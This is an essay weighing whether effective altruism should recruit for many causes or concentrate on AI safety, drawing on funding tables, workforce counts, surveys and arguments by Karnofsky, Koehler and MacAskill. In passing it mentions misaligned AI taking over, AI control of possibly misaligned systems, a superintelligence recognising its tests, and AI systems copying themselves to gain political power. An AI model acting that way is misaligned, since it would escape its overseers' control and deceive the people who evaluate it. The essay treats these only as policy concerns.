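One response to such uncertain estimates is to support several causes. Karnofsky's essay defends a form of this he calls *worldview diversification*, which means putting substantial resources behind each worldview one finds highly plausible. A worldview, in his sense, is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a particular kind of giving. Some of these beliefs are factual, such as how likely a catastrophe is, and others are moral, such as how much a chicken's suffering counts compared with a person's.

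He begins with the case against it. By the estimates he used in 2016, the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages could give a hen the equivalent of an extra year of life for about one cent. Someone who values a human year and a hen year equally should think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. Someone who values the human year 100 times as much should still prefer the campaigns by a factor of 100, and someone who thinks chickens don't matter morally should give the campaigns nothing. One option is probably far better than the other, so a funder who cares only about expected value might put everything into the more promising one.

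Karnofsky's main answer is *diminishing returns*, meaning each extra dollar or worker adds less than the one before. He guessed that in a cause like AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums to spend and is considering ten worldviews. One sum does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others. Putting all ten sums into the best worldview does 10 units of good, while giving one sum to each does 5 + 9 = 14. With these returns, spreading the money is better unless the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky says that a difference of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

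His second reason is for cases where there may be no common scale, as when people disagree about whether animals count. He imagines people with different values making a deal before they learn which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who becomes very rich will support everyone's most important causes until returns fall sharply. The rich person would achieve about half as much for their own favourite cause, but the others would be far better off. By 2018, according to a summary of his *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky was proposing to divide the money into "buckets" for different worldviews, based partly on how plausible each was and how much was at stake if it was right.

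Karnofsky thought diversification made no sense for a person giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest. A student choosing a career is more like that donor, since one person can usually do more by specialising. But someone who advises a thousand students is more like a large funder, because if all thousand go into AI safety, the last few will probably add much less than the first few.

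### Who covers the other causes

Even if the world should spread its effort across many causes, EA doesn't have to do the same. Governments, charities and other movements already work on most of EA's causes. If they would support global health anyway, EA could recruit for AI safety and the world would still support a variety of causes.

This reply works best for global health, which can attract large sums without new EA members. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, with about half going to GiveWell's recommended charities, though it called this a one-off surge. Coefficient Giving has also said that its largest grant ever, $276 million co-funded with GiveWell, went to the Against Malaria Foundation. The biggest funder of AI safety therefore still funds other causes,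 and malaria work still has money when an EA group concentrates on AI.

The reply is weaker for causes that few other people support. Advocacy against factory farming receives a small fraction of the money that pet shelters do, and nobody has promised to replace the animal advocates whom EA stops recruiting. Another commenter on Clatterbuck's paper believed, without giving figures, that funding for global poverty and animals was holding up but that funding for existential risks other than AI had "fallen dramatically". The commenter thought the drop was a mistake because AI could make pandemics and nuclear war more likely. Clatterbuck, who said she was no expert on this funding, replied that a funder with a fixed budget for all existential risks can only give more to AI by giving less to the others.

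Money also can't replace everything a recruiter does. A donor can pay for more bednets, but a student who never hears about factory farming will not know that they could work on it. A recruiter who relies on other people to cover a cause should check that those people are recruiting for it as well as funding it.

### How much the next AI safety worker adds

AI safety has grown since many of these arguments began. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese counted workers organisation by organisation and estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalent workers in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other work. Based on a fitted trend, he estimated that the technical workforce was growing by 21% a year.

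The count is rough. A technical researcher at a university objected that it covers only people at AI safety organisations and so misses many who do similar work elsewhere, and McAleese agreed. He had credited one institute with 25 people, but someone there thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. His technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The true number is probably higher, since the introduction to EA quoted earlier gives a figure of a few thousand researchers.

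Funding has grown much faster. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, updated in November) estimates what each major funder gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. Its publisher, Manifund, is a platform that itself funds AI safety projects.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
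| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $200 million |
| Ten smaller funders together | about $97 million | about $402 million |
| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals count some money twice because some of these funders give to each other. The 2026 figures are also partly targets and guesses. For example, the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says the funder will commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field-building alone, up from $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025.

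On the earlier assumption about doublings of the workforce, a person who joined the field in 2025, when it had 1,100 people, added about 36% as much as one who joined in 2022, when it had 400. If Karnofsky's guess about money also holds for people, the figure is about 49%. Either figure weakens the case for focused recruitment, but a cause that was ten times as good as the alternatives in 2022 would still be well ahead.

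Both calculations also assume that the amount of useful work stays the same. That amount may be growing, because more capable AI systems create new dangers and give researchers more to study. A capable recruit also becomes more valuable when funding arrives faster than existing people can spend it well. The workforce grew less than threefold in three years by McAleese's figures, while funding more than tripled in one year by Manifund's.

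Many people therefore think the field is far too small. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that AI companies' spending on safety is a rounding error compared with their spending on making AI more powerful. Coefficient Giving says that transformative AI may arrive soon and that "the world isn't ready for it". In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a staff member there writes that donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years but have very few people to help them choose projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The post is a job advertisement, so the staff member has a reason to make the work sound important, but a shortage is consistent with the growth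 in funding.

A field can be far too small and still have diminishing returns. The next worker may add less than the last one did but still more than they would in any other cause. How much they add depends on who they are and what they do. Someone who can direct $30 million well may add more now than in 2022, while a beginner who needs supervision may add less if experienced researchers are already busy. Some parts of the field also have very few people working on them. Dickens, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, found few benchmarks or safeguards for how AI systems treat animals. MacAskill thinks people who enter neglected areas of AGI preparedness generally do more good than additional technical safety researchers.

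## Whether a broad movement produces better AI safety work

Someone can think AI is the world's most important problem and still want EA to recruit for many causes. They may believe that people who have compared causes and argued about ethics handle AI better than people who have only studied AI. This is an *instrumental* case for breadth, in which breadth matters only for its effect on AI. Anyone who supports breadth only for this reason would have to prefer a narrower movement if it handled AI better.

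The case for a broad movement depends on two claims. The first is that EA's way of thinking improves work on AI, and the second is that people learn to think this way only in a movement that keeps several causes open. Evidence for the first claim may not support the second, because an AI safety course could teach students to question their plans and reason about ethics without covering other causes such as malaria.

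### Building fields or building EA

In June 2023, about seven months after FTX collapsed, some members of the EA movement wanted to put less effort into EA itself and more into separate fields such as AI safety, biosecurity and farmed animal welfare. *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se* (2023), by Arden Koehler, who directs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, goes through the reasons she thought they had.

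| Reason to favour separate fields | Koehler's verdict |
|---|---|
| People are more confident that some problems matter far more than others | Strong, if the confidence is justified |
| An AI catastrophe may come soon | Strong, if justified, but only for AI |
| Fields are easier to build than before | Strong |
| FTX damaged EA's name | Some reason, but not a strong one |
| EA attracts people like Sam Bankman-Fried | Fairly weak |
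| EA has too many competing interests | Mostly weak |
| EA puts too many things under one label | Not strong |
| Building EA is going badly | False, leaving FTX aside |

She guessed that a modest shift towards separate fields was right. On FTX, she wanted someone to collect figures such as applications for careers advice and conferences. As far as she knew, these were holding up, but she had not really checked. She also doubted that separate fields would keep out someone like Bankman-Fried, since a field that offered the chance to save the world from a pandemic might attract the same kind of person.

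A colleague suggested that people could avoid many quarrels by saying only that they wanted AI or biosecurity to go well. Koehler thought this would give up one of EA's main attractions, the attempt to work out which problems matter most. She admitted that she might be generalising from what attracted her to EA.

Her reasons for continuing to invest heavily in EA were mostly about flexibility. People who aim to do good in general find it easier to ask whether their whole field is a mistake, and they can move to another. They notice questions that fall between fields, such as how AI affects the risk of nuclear war, and problems that have no field yet. Because many of them have not committed to a cause, they can still be persuaded to take up the one with the best arguments, which is how many members came to work on existential risk.

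Some of this matters less to someone who already ranks AI as the most pressing problem. Koehler suspected that the real disagreement was over how confident anyone could be in that ranking, and she accepted that EA would probably be worth much less if the ranking were clearly right. But someone who ranks AI first still has reason to want critics. Some people thought effective altruists had sped up AI development. Koehler replied that if they had, moving resources from EA to AI safety would make things worse, because it would bring more people into the field and leave fewer sceptics to ask whether the field was doing any good.

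A commenter whose research team covered several causes agreed, saying that an organisation devoted to one cause rarely announces that its cause has become less important, and that the need to raise funds always discourages it from doing so. Asked where this was already happening, the commenter did not want to name organisations, so readers could not check the claim. Another commenter feared the opposite mistake, in which people discuss EA in the abstract and imagine that they are doing good. Working on a concrete problem builds expertise and exposes errors quickly. That is true of handing out bednets, but less so of AI safety, because nobody can test a safety method on systems that don't exist yet. Outside critics are therefore more useful in AI safety than in a field where people can learn quickly from failures.

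### What Koehler thinks AI work needs

By September 2025, 80,000 Hours had made AI its focus. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Koehler (2025) argues that her team should keep teaching EA's ideas and encouraging people to join the community. To persuade people who agree with the focus on AI, she considers only what EA does for AI, leaving aside the benefit of having people who could move to another problem if it became more pressing.

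She uses "making AI go well" broadly, to include preventing misaligned systems from taking over, stopping people from using AI to seize power, deciding how to treat AI systems that might have experiences, and working out what a good future would look like. Her argument is less useful to a recruiter who wants only engineers for technical safety research.

Koehler first argues that nobody has a dependable method for making AI go well, so people have to keep checking whether their work helps and change course when it doesn't. She compares the effort to a startup that is still trying out products, not a factory that could simply hire more workers. One counterargument is that people now have a better idea of what to do. Koehler agrees this is true in some areas, such as controls on computer chips, but points out that many concerns, including AI-enabled power grabs, have come up only recently.

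Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who funded both AI safety and EA community building, supported her in the comments. When Rose started in 2020, EA seemed necessary just to get people thinking about catastrophic risks from AI. The field had since grown a great deal, but Rose thought it very unlikely that people had already found all the considerations and projects that would matter.

Second, Koehler argues that AI safety work needs people who reason explicitly about right and wrong. Common sense does not settle what rights an AI system should have, or whether it would be good for the United States to win a race to AGI. The AI industry offers a lot of money, power and excitement, and she thinks moral communities help their members resist these temptations by rewarding them for doing the right thing.

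In reply to the fair objection that people can behave well without talking about morality, Koehler says this is easier when they have enough experience for their instincts to be right. A doctor can treat patients well by following habits the profession has refined over generations, but nobody has such experience with digital minds. Explicit moral reasoning, like the ability to compare causes, matters more for a grantmaker than for an engineer with clear instructions.

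Koehler then argues that EA provides both qualities, at least to some extent. It teaches ideas such as *scope sensitivity* (caring more when more is at stake) and *moral patienthood* (whose interests count). It has also produced or developed unusual moral ideas, including earning to give, concern for invertebrate welfare, and work on *s-risks* (risks of suffering on an enormous scale).

Of these examples, invertebrate welfare best supports the case for a movement with many causes. People who have spent years asking whether shrimp can suffer have a head start on the same question about AI systems, and a movement that had recruited only for AI safety might have had no such people. Most of Koehler's other points support teaching EA's ideas but do not show that EA must also recruit for other causes.

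Koehler shared the memo at a meeting of people who coordinate EA's community building, and one of them doubted that teaching the concepts achieves much. This person thought EA mainly finds people who already like to think this way, connects them, and helps newcomers learn quickly. Koehler thought her team often did develop or spread the ideas. If the sceptic is right, EA changes how people think less than Koehler hopes, though finding such people would still be useful. A focused recruiter could look for them too, for instance by asking applicants to an AI safety course to argue against their own plans.

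### The alternatives to EA

EA could be imperfect and still be the best movement for the job. Koehler compared it with three others, though she warned that she did not know them well. One was the School of Moral Ambition, a newer organisation that Rutger Bregman helped launch.

| Community | Prepares people for new problems | Explicitly moral | Produces new moral ideas | Main focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
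| EA | Yes, at least somewhat | Yes | Yes | Doing the most good |
| Rationalists | Yes | Less so | Yes | Better reasoning, with a focus on AI |
| AI safety professionals outside both | Doubtful | Mostly not | Mostly not | AI |
| School of Moral Ambition | Plausibly | Yes | Not yet | Other problems |

She thought the AI safety professionals were trying to look normal and get sensible measures adopted, which left little room for big moral questions. She also thought their concern with human interests made it awkward for them to discuss rights for AI systems.

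Koehler's comparison uses standards on which EA was likely to do well. It could also have asked which community has the most technical skill, political influence or public trust. EA may make public trust harder for AI safety researchers to earn. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how these researchers, many of them close to EA, built their own system of training, funding and publishing outside universities. They gained speed, but gave up the peer review and formal credentials that help other scientists earn public confidence.

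Koehler saw a case for a new movement that would combine EA's qualities with a focus on AI, but expected it to be slow to build and likely to fail. She also called it a reasonable strategy to add those qualities to the existing AI safety community. This concedes a lot to focused recruitment, because an AI safety group could agree with almost everything in her memo and simply add ethics and strategy to its own course. To show that adding them would not be enough, she would need her 2023 argument that people question a field less when everyone around them works in it.

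### Whether EA-minded people do better work

Several supporters of EA also point to results. Rose thought effective altruists in AI safety were still outperforming others person for person, for example by starting useful new research agendas. Caleb Parikh, another commenter, thought almost all the "top-tier positive contributors" to shaping AGI had EA-type values, though some would not call themselves effective altruists. He named 13 people who had written on the EA Forum and who he thought were at least close to EA, including Nanda, Greenblatt, Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

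MacAskill quoted Parikh's list two weeks later. Other people had pressed him to make this argument, and he gave it as an additional reason for keeping EA involved in AI, since many of the best examples were too sensitive to publish. He argued that the most valuable work usually comes from understanding the whole problem, finding something important that almost nobody is doing, and doing it. He mentioned *AI control*, which tries to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be misaligned, and information security. He also thought EA made people more willing to make personal sacrifices. Kokotajlo, for example, gave up a large part of his family's wealth so he could speak freely.

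Greenblatt gives a related reason for recruiting longtermists as well as AI safety researchers. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, reaches somewhat different people at a different stage, so he does not think it can fully replace this recruitment.

MacAskill's explanation is believable, but a list of names is poor evidence for it. Parikh acknowledged that he knows a lot of effective altruists, and he gave no figure for how common EA's values are in the field. If 80% of AI safety workers share those values, those who do would produce about 80% of the best work even if they were no better than their colleagues.

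Some of the names also have little to do with recruitment. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about a decade before anyone used the name "effective altruism", so EA cannot have recruited him. At most, his case shows that values like EA's go together with early concern about AI. Parikh acknowledged that EA might have attracted such people in its early days and since lost the ability to do so.

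A commenter, David T, objected that the answer depends on what "top-tier" means. If it means the institutes that EA considers best at preventing an AI catastrophe, many of their staff will share EA's values, because EA has spent years sending people there. If it means the jobs with the most influence over how companies build AI, far fewer of the people in them will. Probably few effective altruists research cultural bias in AI or AI's effects on employment, but David T doubted that EA organisations would count such research as top-tier.

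Funding and personal connections also complicate the comparison. According to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, donors with ties to EA dominate the funding of AI safety outside companies. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said it was much easier to consider someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

Unequal funding could make effective altruists look more talented than other researchers even if they are not. Suppose a field has 300 effective altruists and 700 other researchers, and one in ten of each group would do outstanding work if funded. If funders support 60% of the effective altruists and 20% of the others, the field gets 18 outstanding researchers from EA and 14 from elsewhere. Effective altruists then make up 30% of the field but 56% of its outstanding researchers, and each is three times as likely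 as an outsider to become one. An observer who knows all 18 from EA but only 7 of the other 14 will think that EA produces 72% of the best people.

Rose and Parikh may still be right. Funders may prefer effective altruists because they are better at the work. To test that, someone would have to compare effective altruists with other people who had similar skills and funding, and neither Parikh nor MacAskill did.

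Close ties can also affect which work people admire. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, "misguided". He blamed it on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Hendrycks may be wrong about interpretability, but his complaint casts some doubt on the claim that EA teaches people to think independently. A movement with many causes can still have a small social circle, in which most of its AI safety workers hear the same opinions from the same friends.

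### Influence over AI companies

Another commenter, titotal, objected that the people who shape AGI most are those building it, and doubted that almost all of them shared EA's values. The most influential, OpenAI head Sam Altman, broke with EA publicly after board members connected to it tried to fire him. Parikh answered that he had meant people who make AI go better, not everyone who influences it. That clarifies his claim but makes it less impressive, because effective altruists could do most of the best safety research and still have little effect if AI companies ignored it.

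Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, was more worried about effective altruists who do get into AI companies. She called EA's work on AI safety "a talent program for Anthropic". Koehler had described EA as constantly willing to reconsider its methods, but Elmore thought it had settled on one method, getting powerful jobs in or around AI companies. She argued that bringing more students into EA as it is now would not teach them to make flexible decisions.

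Ben West replied that effective altruists do far more than their share of the unglamorous work. He thought they made up less than 25% of the teams that deal with misuse at leading AI companies, but more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on. Elmore did not dispute his figures, but worried that people who train for safety work that depends on the leading companies will tend to end up working for them. Another commenter thought that friendships within a single community had made people less willing to oppose the companies.

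The careers of MATS alumni give some idea of where AI safety training leads. In a discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a commenter quoted an analysis that found 49% of alumni working on alignment or control, 29% doing independent alignment research, and 1.4% working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). A commenter from MATS gave a less favorable ratio, based on tracking alumni careers over time, of eight in safety jobs for every one in capabilities.

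Either ratio suggests that most MATS alumni stay in safety. But a safety researcher at Anthropic counts as a success in these figures, whereas Elmore would see that person as part of the problem. The figures do not show how many of the safety jobs are at AI companies. They also cover all MATS alumni, whether or not they were involved in EA.

One commenter in the same discussion suggested that earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk may have done more harm than good, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of them. The grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who wrote the post replied that without those efforts the world would be facing the same dangers with less understanding and less time to prepare.

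This argument applies to any recruitment into AI, including by AI-focused groups, which also send people to the companies and perhaps send more of them. A broad movement could help if it kept some members who were willing to criticise the companies and whose careers did not depend on them. In 2023 Koehler hoped EA would play that role, and Elmore complains that by 2025 it was failing to.

### How people entered the field

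Surveys of AI safety workers can show how they entered the field. The EA Survey is not much help because it covers how people in the movement found it, and so misses AI safety workers who never joined. Open Philanthropy's 2020 and 2023 surveys are more useful. They covered people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and policy organisations and promising people early in their careers.

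The 2023 survey had 329 respondents. One question asked them to list, without any suggestions, the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the results, including these:

| Influence | Share who listed it |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| EA Global or EAGx conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
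| Will MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |
| An online AI safety course | 2% |

In all, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy was funding. Open Philanthropy warns that the figures may be skewed, because it found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, and because people may have thought of its grantees when it was asking the questions.

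The table is consistent with a large role for EA, since 80,000 Hours covered many causes at the time and EA Global is the movement's main conference. But the most common answer, university groups, included both EA groups and AI safety groups, so the published table cannot show which kind works better. MATS and the online course were also very new when most respondents were choosing their careers, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well they work.

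The survey mostly captured what influenced people between 2020 and 2022. The grantmaker thinks EA brought many more people into impactful AI safety work before 2023 than it has since, and that newcomers now more often discover AI safety directly. This fits Zabel's impression that the message about existential risk was bringing in more people by 2023. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, but it does not say how many applicants knew about EA.

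The grantmaker also collected the career stories of nine people, and admits it picked them partly to support its argument. Five mention EA as part of their route into the field. The other four came mainly through books, AI safety programmes, or the AI safety community at Harvard. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the research organisation Apollo Research, said someone gave him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He later went through MATS and does not think Apollo would exist without it.

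Two of the five especially support the case for a movement with many causes. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours, first found GiveWell while searching for the most effective charities. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter and then to AI risk, and ranks his university's EA group as the most important influence on him. A group that advertised only AI safety might not have attracted either of them at first.

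But coming through EA is different from needing EA. There were few other ways in before 2023, and some people would have arrived anyway. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance, met people at Oxford's EA group who were already thinking about AI safety, and guesses that this made her take the subject seriously about six months sooner. If she is right, EA can claim credit for about six months of her work and not for her whole career. (The six months are worth more if AGI is near, since they make up a tenth of a five-year career and only a fortieth of a twenty-year one.)

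Even where EA was essential, it may not have needed to be broad. Brewer's friends argued with her about AI, and an AI safety group could have done the same. Similarly, even if many of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter from AI company staff, turned out to have come through EA, a group focused on AI might also have been able to recruit them.

A better test would compare similar universities, some with an EA group and some with an AI safety group, and count how many students from each were doing useful AI work after one, three and five years. It would also have to count students who took jobs building more powerful AI, and people would have to agree beforehand on what work counted as useful.

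### Whether adaptability pays when time is short

Koehler's argument depends heavily on adaptability, and people disagree about when that is most valuable. One commenter on Koehler's 2023 post thought adaptability mattered most if AI timelines were longer than 30 years. Over decades, governments and technologies change, people learn more about which problems matter, and other parts of society may take over work on AI safety. A movement that can change its priorities then has many chances to do so. It can also use a wider range of skills, and its recruits have time to recruit others.

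The same reader thought a movement devoted to AI safety would be better if AI came within ten years, and suggested planning for both cases. Some people could work only on AI for the next decade and then reconsider, while others built a movement around EA's principles.

Another commenter argued the opposite, that short timelines make an adaptable movement more valuable, because they would probably be stranger, with more happening each year. If people had one year between the first AI system with feelings and the moment when society permanently fixed its values, EA could ask its members to drop what they were doing and work on digital minds. If they had 100 years, digital minds would become an ordinary academic subject and nobody would need EA for it. MacAskill agrees that faster progress makes adaptability more important, as does Koehler in a 2025 memo.

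The most useful kind of work can change more times over a long timeline, though it may change more often per year over a short one. People also need time to switch to new work. Suppose the most useful kind of work changes once, halfway between now and AGI. A specialist does 10 units of good a year before the change and 4 a year afterwards. An adaptable person does 8 a year throughout, but loses some time to learning the new work.

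| Time until AGI | Specialist | Adaptable, six months to switch | Adaptable, one month to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 14 | 12 | 15.3 |
| 4 years | 28 | 28 | 31.3 |
| 10 years | 70 | 76 | 79.3 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why both commenters could be right. Adaptability helps with ten years left even if switching is slow, but with two years left it helps only people who can switch quickly. A grantmaker or policy adviser may need a few weeks to read about a new danger, while a researcher learning a new branch of computer science may need much longer.

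AI could make a specialist's skills obsolete. A commenter on the capacity-building post guessed that about half of the people who start serious work on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Another replied that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the situation and what might be done about it, rather than from research. If the first commenter is right, communicators and organisers will stay useful for longer than researchers, and a broad movement may find more of them.

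The example covers people who are already working, but new recruits take time to become useful. A student who needs three years will miss a change that comes next year, however adaptable they are. The grantmaker says some university students have become useful in less than a year, which would make student recruitment worthwhile on shorter timelines than MacAskill's three-year figure allows. If recruits take longer, the argument that fast change rewards adaptability is mainly a reason to keep the adaptable people EA already has and make it easy for them to move.

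## MacAskill's proposal to widen the AI agenda

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, published in October 2025, MacAskill proposed that EA take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, rather than concentrating on AI safety, and keep its other causes. He rejected two attitudes he saw around him. Some people treat EA as a legacy movement that members should let go so that they can get on with AI safety. Others want it to return to its classic causes, such as global health and animal welfare.

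MacAskill calls his work on this transition "AGI preparedness". It means working out where rapid AI-driven change might lead, what problems it could cause and what people should do about them now.

### The causes he would add

MacAskill's case for preparing rests on how fast he expects the world to change, as he and Fin Moorhouse explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the amount of cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount people can do. Once AI does about as much research as people, total research effort would rise sharply. They think a century of technological progress would then probably fit into less than ten years.

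People and institutions would not speed up to match. If the 20th century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If AI speeds up research much less than this, most of the problems in the table could still arise, but governments would have more time to deal with them, and the case for a special effort by EA would be weaker.

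| Cause | What could go wrong | What people could do now |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | A ruler with loyal AI soldiers and officials no longer needs human supporters, who might refuse orders | Spread data centres and chip production across democracies |
| AI character | AI systems behave badly in rare but important cases, such as when a president gives an order that may be unconstitutional | Decide in advance how they should respond |
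| AI welfare and rights | Companies create vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether they can suffer | Research which protections would make sense |
| Epistemic disruption (damage to people's ability to find out what is true) | AI makes false claims more convincing, or people become so wary that they ignore true ones | Build tools that check arguments and make forecasts |
| Space governance | The first country or company to exploit resources beyond Earth turns a brief lead into lasting dominance | Agree limits before anyone can do it |

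MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about *gradual disempowerment*, in which people hand one task after another to AI systems until they have little influence left. Each step could be voluntary, and competition might push people to continue even if they ended up worse off.

The paper calls such problems *grand challenges* and sets a low threshold for them. Decisions about the problem must change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between immediate extinction and an ideal civilisation. A cause can meet this threshold and still matter far less than AI takeover, so the paper's list offers causes that recruits could work on but doesn't rank them.

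### Why not leave them to an aligned AI?

Someone who wants EA to stay focused on alignment could reply that recruits should work on alignment now, however AI turns out. If superintelligent AI is badly misaligned, it will take over and nothing in the table will matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve the other problems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. They see little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to develop expertise in it.

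Their main objection is that other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A political leader or company executive could use moderately capable AI to seize a country. They expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, because AI can more easily help powerful people seize control than seize it itself against everyone's wishes. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence built afterwards might be aligned with the people who had seized power.

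Some opportunities also disappear as events unfold. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, which would give them a reason to agree now to share. The first country to build superintelligence would no longer have that reason. The authors expected major new space-law agreements by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years.

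These examples are a good answer to the claim that everything except alignment can wait. They are a weaker argument for recruiting students, because some of the opportunities will be gone before a new student is ready. If space law takes as long to learn as AI safety, a student who joins a group in late 2026 will start useful work about two years after the expected negotiations, while an experienced international lawyer could help in time. The best recruits for the most urgent of these causes are therefore professionals and existing members who can switch.

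### How much of the movement he has in mind

MacAskill wants the added causes to make up 30% or more of EA's curricula and about 50% of its online debate. He would like 15% of people in EA to work on them for now, rising to 30%.

Thirty percent of an eight-week introductory course is nearly two and a half weeks. The share of people is harder to convert into a headcount because nobody keeps a membership list. Based on the 2019 estimate of 2,300 highly engaged members, 15% would be about 345 people and 30% about 690. McAleese counted around 1,100 people working on AI safety in 2025, so even 345 people would create a field almost a third as large.

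It makes sense for members to debate a problem, such as what rights an AI system should have, long before anyone will pay them to work on it. But newcomers might spend over a quarter of a course on problems that hardly any employer is hiring for, which could frustrate them.

The shares also matter to people who care about other causes. If a course already spends two weeks on AI safety, adding almost two and a half on the rest of the AI transition would make more than half of it about AI. MacAskill wants to keep global health and animal welfare, but the added weeks would have to replace other material. A student who joined out of concern about malaria could fairly say the movement had narrowed, even if an AI safety researcher could fairly say it had broadened.

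### Growth and culture

MacAskill distinguishes between growing the movement, which means attracting more people and money, and cultivating its culture, which affects how well they are used. He supports the distinction with a *production function*, the kind of formula economists use to relate inputs to output. In its simplest form it is:

*V* = *q* × *F*(*M*, *P*)

Here *V* is the good the movement does, *M* is its money and *P* is its people. *F* is the good that money and those people would do with ordinary judgement, and *q* is the quality of the movement's judgement relative to ordinary judgement. Because *q* multiplies *F*, an improvement in judgement is worth more when the movement has more resources. Raising *q* from 1 to 1.1 adds 10 units of good if *F* is 100, and 30 if more money and people have raised *F* to 300.

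Manifund estimates that AI safety funding will rise from about $570 million in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026. Spending it 10% better would be like adding $57 million in 2025 and $185 million in 2026. EA has also recovered from the FTX scandal. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the community is growing by about 20% a year and that effective giving grew by 40–50% in the past year, to about $1.8 billion.

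However, better judgement also makes each new recruit more valuable, so the formula alone does not show that an organiser should work on culture instead of growth. The choice depends on how much effort each takes. Suppose a year's effort could either attract 100 recruits or raise *q* by 10%. In a movement of 1,000 people, the recruits would increase its size by 10%, so the two choices would be roughly equal if money grew in proportion. In a movement of 10,000, they would increase it by only 1%, and the improvement in judgement would be about ten times as valuable. But if changing the habits of 1,000 people takes a year's effort, changing those of 10,000 probably takes more.

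Growth can also change a group's culture. If a group doubles every year, at least half of its members will always have less than a year's experience and may not yet have learned the habits that MacAskill values. An organiser who accepts his argument therefore has a reason to care about what a course teaches as well as how many people finish it.

### Whether these causes need effective altruists

MacAskill's proposal depends on the added causes being neglected, suiting people with an EA mindset and having room for them.

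The evidence of neglect is strongest for AI character and AI welfare. In the February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill said that even at the leading companies, a few people decide how AI systems behave towards their millions of users. Google DeepMind reportedly had no team working on AI character. He expected AI welfare to become mainstream within about five years, but thought almost nobody yet took it seriously. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he complained that companies were racing to build AGI with no vision of how people would live alongside trillions of AI beings. He had no idea himself what a good version of that society would look like.

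Concentration of power is less clearly neglected. Few people work on coups carried out with AI, but constitutional lawyers, political scientists and human rights groups have spent decades trying to prevent ordinary coups, and much of what they know should apply to AI coups too. A count of effective altruists working on the problem would miss all of these people. Some of them may need only a briefing on AI, which would be quicker than training a student in constitutional law.

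MacAskill discussed with Wiblin whether the causes suit effective altruists, and said he wants people who are careful, ethically concerned and "very kinda nerdy", and who will think about bizarre questions without a partisan ideology. AI rights raises questions of this kind. If AI systems deserve political representation, the obvious rule is one vote each, but that would give the most power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. Companies will also have reasons to build AI companions that seem to have feelings, and other reasons to train AI systems to deny having any, so what a system says about its feelings may be poor evidence of whether it has them.

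Readers of his draft told MacAskill that alignment needs this mindset just as much. Researchers can spend their careers improving today's models, but aligning a superintelligence means planning for a system that may recognise every test and reason for the equivalent of millions of years. Some alignment researchers thought colleagues who kept this larger problem in mind added much more than those who treated safety as a job. This further supports EA, as MacAskill says, but it weakens the argument for sending effective altruists to the new causes in particular, since they would be unusually valuable in alignment too.

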